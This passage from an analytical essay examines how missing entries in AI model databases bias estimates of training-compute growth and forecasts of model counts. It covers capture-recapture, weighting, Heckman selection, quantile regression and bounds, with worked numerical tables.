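Epidemiologists often use the method to audit medical databases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine such studies of French hospital records. One compared the records with a national reference centre's cases of hantavirus fever and estimated that the hospital records contained 37% of all cases. Another estimated 73% for invasive meningococcal infections.

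*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a study at a French hospital, gives six conditions for the method. The lists must use the same definition of a case, cover the same place and period, and describe a population that doesn't change. Each case must be equally easy to capture, the analyst must recognise every case that is on both lists, and the lists must be independent. For AI models, using the same definition is a problem, because one compiler may list every version of a model and another only the family. Equal ease of capture and independence matter most for compute trends.

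High-compute models are easier to find, so both lists will tend to contain them, and the large overlap makes coverage look better than it is. Doing the calculation separately for each compute class reduces this problem. The table splits the same two lists into two classes.

| Compute class | List 1 | List 2 | On both | Estimated total | Coverage of list 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 100% |
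| Low | 30 | 15 | 3 | 150 | 20% |
| Sum of the classes | 80 | 60 | 48 | 200 | 40% |
| Both classes pooled | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 | 80% |

The estimated total doubles, and all the missing models are in the low-compute class. However, the estimate for that class depends on an overlap of only three models. It would be about 113 with an overlap of four and 225 with an overlap of two. Chapman's adjustment, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, gives 123. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* describes the same weakness in three sets of medical data that had few patients in common. The method is therefore least precise for low-compute models, where the gaps are probably largest. Analysts also can't be sure which class a model belongs to if it has no compute figure.

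When one list copies from another, the copied entries increase the overlap without providing evidence about how many models are missing. Suppose there are really 200 models and the first list has 80 of them, or 40%. The second compiler finds 20 models independently, eight of which are on the first list, and then copies another 40 from it. The second list now has 60 models, 48 of them shared with the first, so the formula gives a total of 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 models. That puts the first list's coverage at 80%, twice the true figure.

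Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied this problem in official lists of drug users, where one agency often refers people to another. They simulated a population of 200,000 with referrals into one of three lists. Treating the lists as independent gave an estimate of only 154,400.

With three lists, an analyst can model some of the links between them but cannot test every possible link, because a model with every link needs eight parameters and a person can be on the lists in only seven combinations. When Jones and colleagues analysed real data on drug users in England, four models with different links fitted the data perfectly and gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowledge of how the agencies worked could help choose between them.

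Lists of AI models draw on one another. Stanford HAI takes its counts from Epoch AI, and Rahman and colleagues have already searched several leaderboards and model repositories to find models for Epoch AI's database. The database would overlap heavily with any of these sources, partly because one was used to build the other.

A better second list would come from people who had not looked at the database. They could draw a random sample of papers from conference proceedings, decide which ones describe notable models, and only then check how many of those models the database contains. If it contained 48 of 60, they would estimate its coverage of notable models in those proceedings at 80%, with a 90% interval of roughly 70% to 90%. To learn about the growth rate, they would need such a sample for each compute class in early and late years. They would also need other sources for commercial models,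 many of which have no academic documentation.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Once an analyst knows the coverage of each class, they can weight each recorded model by one divided by its class's coverage, so that it also represents the missing models in that class. In the table above, each high-compute model on the first list would count once and each low-compute model five times. If the two classes have average log compute of 24 and 20, weighting lowers the list's average from 22.5 to 21.0. If the list were complete ten years later, the unweighted trend would be about 0.15 OOM a year too slow, and weighting would remove this error.

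The method assumes that every model had some chance of inclusion and that the recorded models in each class resemble the missing ones. Weighting cannot account for secret models whose compute differs from that of every recorded model. It also makes estimates less precise. In this example, the 80 weighted models are about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones. If coverage of a class is only 1%, each recorded model counts 100 times, and an error in one model's compute can change the trend.

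### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's method can, in principle, correct for missing values that depend on compute itself. It combines the usual trend line with an equation for whether a compute figure is available:

log10(C) = a + b × t + u

figure available if g × z + v > 0

Here u is how far a model is above or below the trend, z is the set of recorded facts that affect disclosure, g measures their effect, and v covers everything else that affects disclosure. If companies hide the compute of their largest models, u and v are negatively correlated. The method estimates this correlation and adds a term to the trend line to correct for it.

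Heckman's model assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. It also works much better if some variable in z affects disclosure without affecting compute. Otherwise the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality, which can't be checked for the missing figures. Such a variable is hard to find for AI models. The developer's identity and the release date each affect both disclosure and compute. A law that made some developers publish their compute from a certain date might work, if it didn't change how much compute they used.

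The method also needs a value of z for each model without a compute figure, so it can't correct for models that nobody has recorded. It can still help with models that are in the database but have no compute figure, which make up nearly half of notable models.

### Quantile regression

Ordinary least squares fits a line through average log compute, whereas quantile regression fits one through the median or another percentile. The median is less sensitive to extreme values, but missing models can still bias it. If a database lacks the half of all models that used the least compute, the median of the recorded models is the 75th percentile of all models.

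Tracking a high percentile of recorded models can also bias the growth estimate when the database's coverage changes. Suppose that developers release 100 models each year, and the database records the 50 largest in year 0 and the 80 largest in year 10. The 90th percentile of recorded models is then roughly the fifth-largest model in year 0 and the eighth-largest in year 10. If training compute has a spread of 2 OOM, this makes growth look about 0.05 OOM a year too slow.

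An analyst who knew the totals could follow the tenth-largest model in both years instead. So quantile regression gives the right growth rate if the missing models are all below the chosen percentile and the analyst knows how many there are, or if the same share is missing every year. The analyst still has to estimate coverage, but not the missing models' exact compute.

### Bounds

If coverage is unknown, an analyst can assume a plausible number of missing models, add them to the data and refit the trend. The table shows approximate results for Epoch AI's latest fit to 428 notable models. Judging from the number of models in each period, their release dates average about mid-2020, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 years. Each added model is 2 OOM below the original trend line, which is about one standard deviation of the spread around that line.

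| Assumed missing low-compute models | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7x |
| 50 from 2010–2015 | 5.7x |
| 100 from 2010–2015 | 6.1x |
| 100 from January 2023 to September 2025 | 3.8x |
| 100 from each period | 5.2x |

Only about 55 of the 428 models date from 2010–2015, so the second row assumes the database has about half the notable models of those years. A gap that large is enough to move the estimate outside the published interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The direction of the shift depends on the assumption that the missing models used little compute. If 100 early models were missing and each was two orders of magnitude above the trend line, growth would be about 3.6x a year.

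The estimate for the decades before 2010 changes less. Suppose Sevilla and colleagues' 19 models were spread evenly over the period, and another 19 were missing from its first half, each 2 orders of magnitude below the trend line. Adding the missing models would shorten the doubling time from 21 months to about 18, which is still far longer than the doubling time after 2010.

Bounds on the growth rate are only as good as the limits on the number, dates and compute of the missing models. Without such limits, almost any rate is possible. The methods above could supply these limits. For example, if capture-recapture showed that the database had at least 80% of the low-compute notable models from 2010–2015, that would rule out the cases in the second and third rows.

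### Correcting forecasts of model counts

Missing models affect counts more directly than growth rates. If a database misses a random half of the models every year, the estimated growth rate of training compute is still right on average, but every count is half what it should be. This undercount matters to regulators who want to know how many models will exceed a compute threshold.

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval). Epoch AI had identified 33 by mid-2025. They project how much compute developers will use for training, then divide it among models of different sizes according to a parameter, k. In the simplest version, models that each use less than a fraction x of the largest model's compute receive a share x^k of all training compute. If k is 1, models with less than a hundredth of the largest model's compute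 receive 1% of the total. If k is 0.9 they receive 1.6%, and if k is 0.5 they receive 10%.

Kumar and Manning base the division on notable models, which leave out many small ones. The recorded data therefore understate the share of compute that goes to small models, which makes k look too high. As a correction, they consider values of k below 0.9 in an appendix. The formula for the division shows what this does to the counts. If T is total training compute and M is the compute of the largest model, the number of models above a fraction x of the largest is

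number = (T / M) × k / (1 − k) × (x^(k − 1) − 1)

for any k below 1. The table assumes that T is five times M, which is roughly what Epoch AI projects in its own median forecast.

| k | Models within 1 OOM of the largest | Within 2 OOM | Within 3 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 26 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 35 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 45 | 153 |

Lowering k moves compute from a few big models to many small ones, so it barely changes the number of models near the largest, but the number within 3 OOM of the largest more than triples as k falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the largest model's training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, 10^25 FLOP will be more than 3 OOM below it by the end of 2028. The range of 103 to 306 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as a forecast for all published models. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 models a year within 1 OOM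 of the largest should need little correction.

In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI warns about missing models but does not include a parameter for them. It projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, but says that for thresholds far below the largest model, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projections. That factor reflects known models that were not notable or had no compute figure, so it does not account for models Epoch AI had never found.

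Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Forecasts from data up to 2022 missed the 2024 counts by five models on average, and forecasts from data up to 2019 missed them by 8.5. The forecasts and the 2024 counts both come from Epoch AI's database, so a model missing from it would not show up as an error.

Assumptions about late entries matter even more. In its highest scenario, Epoch AI assumes that the number of notable models with a compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021 only because models are entered late. It therefore extends the 25% annual growth of 2010–2021 and projects 310 such models in 2030. In its median scenario, it uses the 18% growth rate for the full period and projects 162.

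Epoch AI argues that including notable models without a compute figure would make little difference by 2030. Extending the trends for all notable base models and for those with a compute figure gives 88 models in 2025, 61 of them with a figure, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with a figure. For this projection to hold, the share with a figure would have to rise from 69% to 90% in five years, although leading developers have recently been disclosing less.
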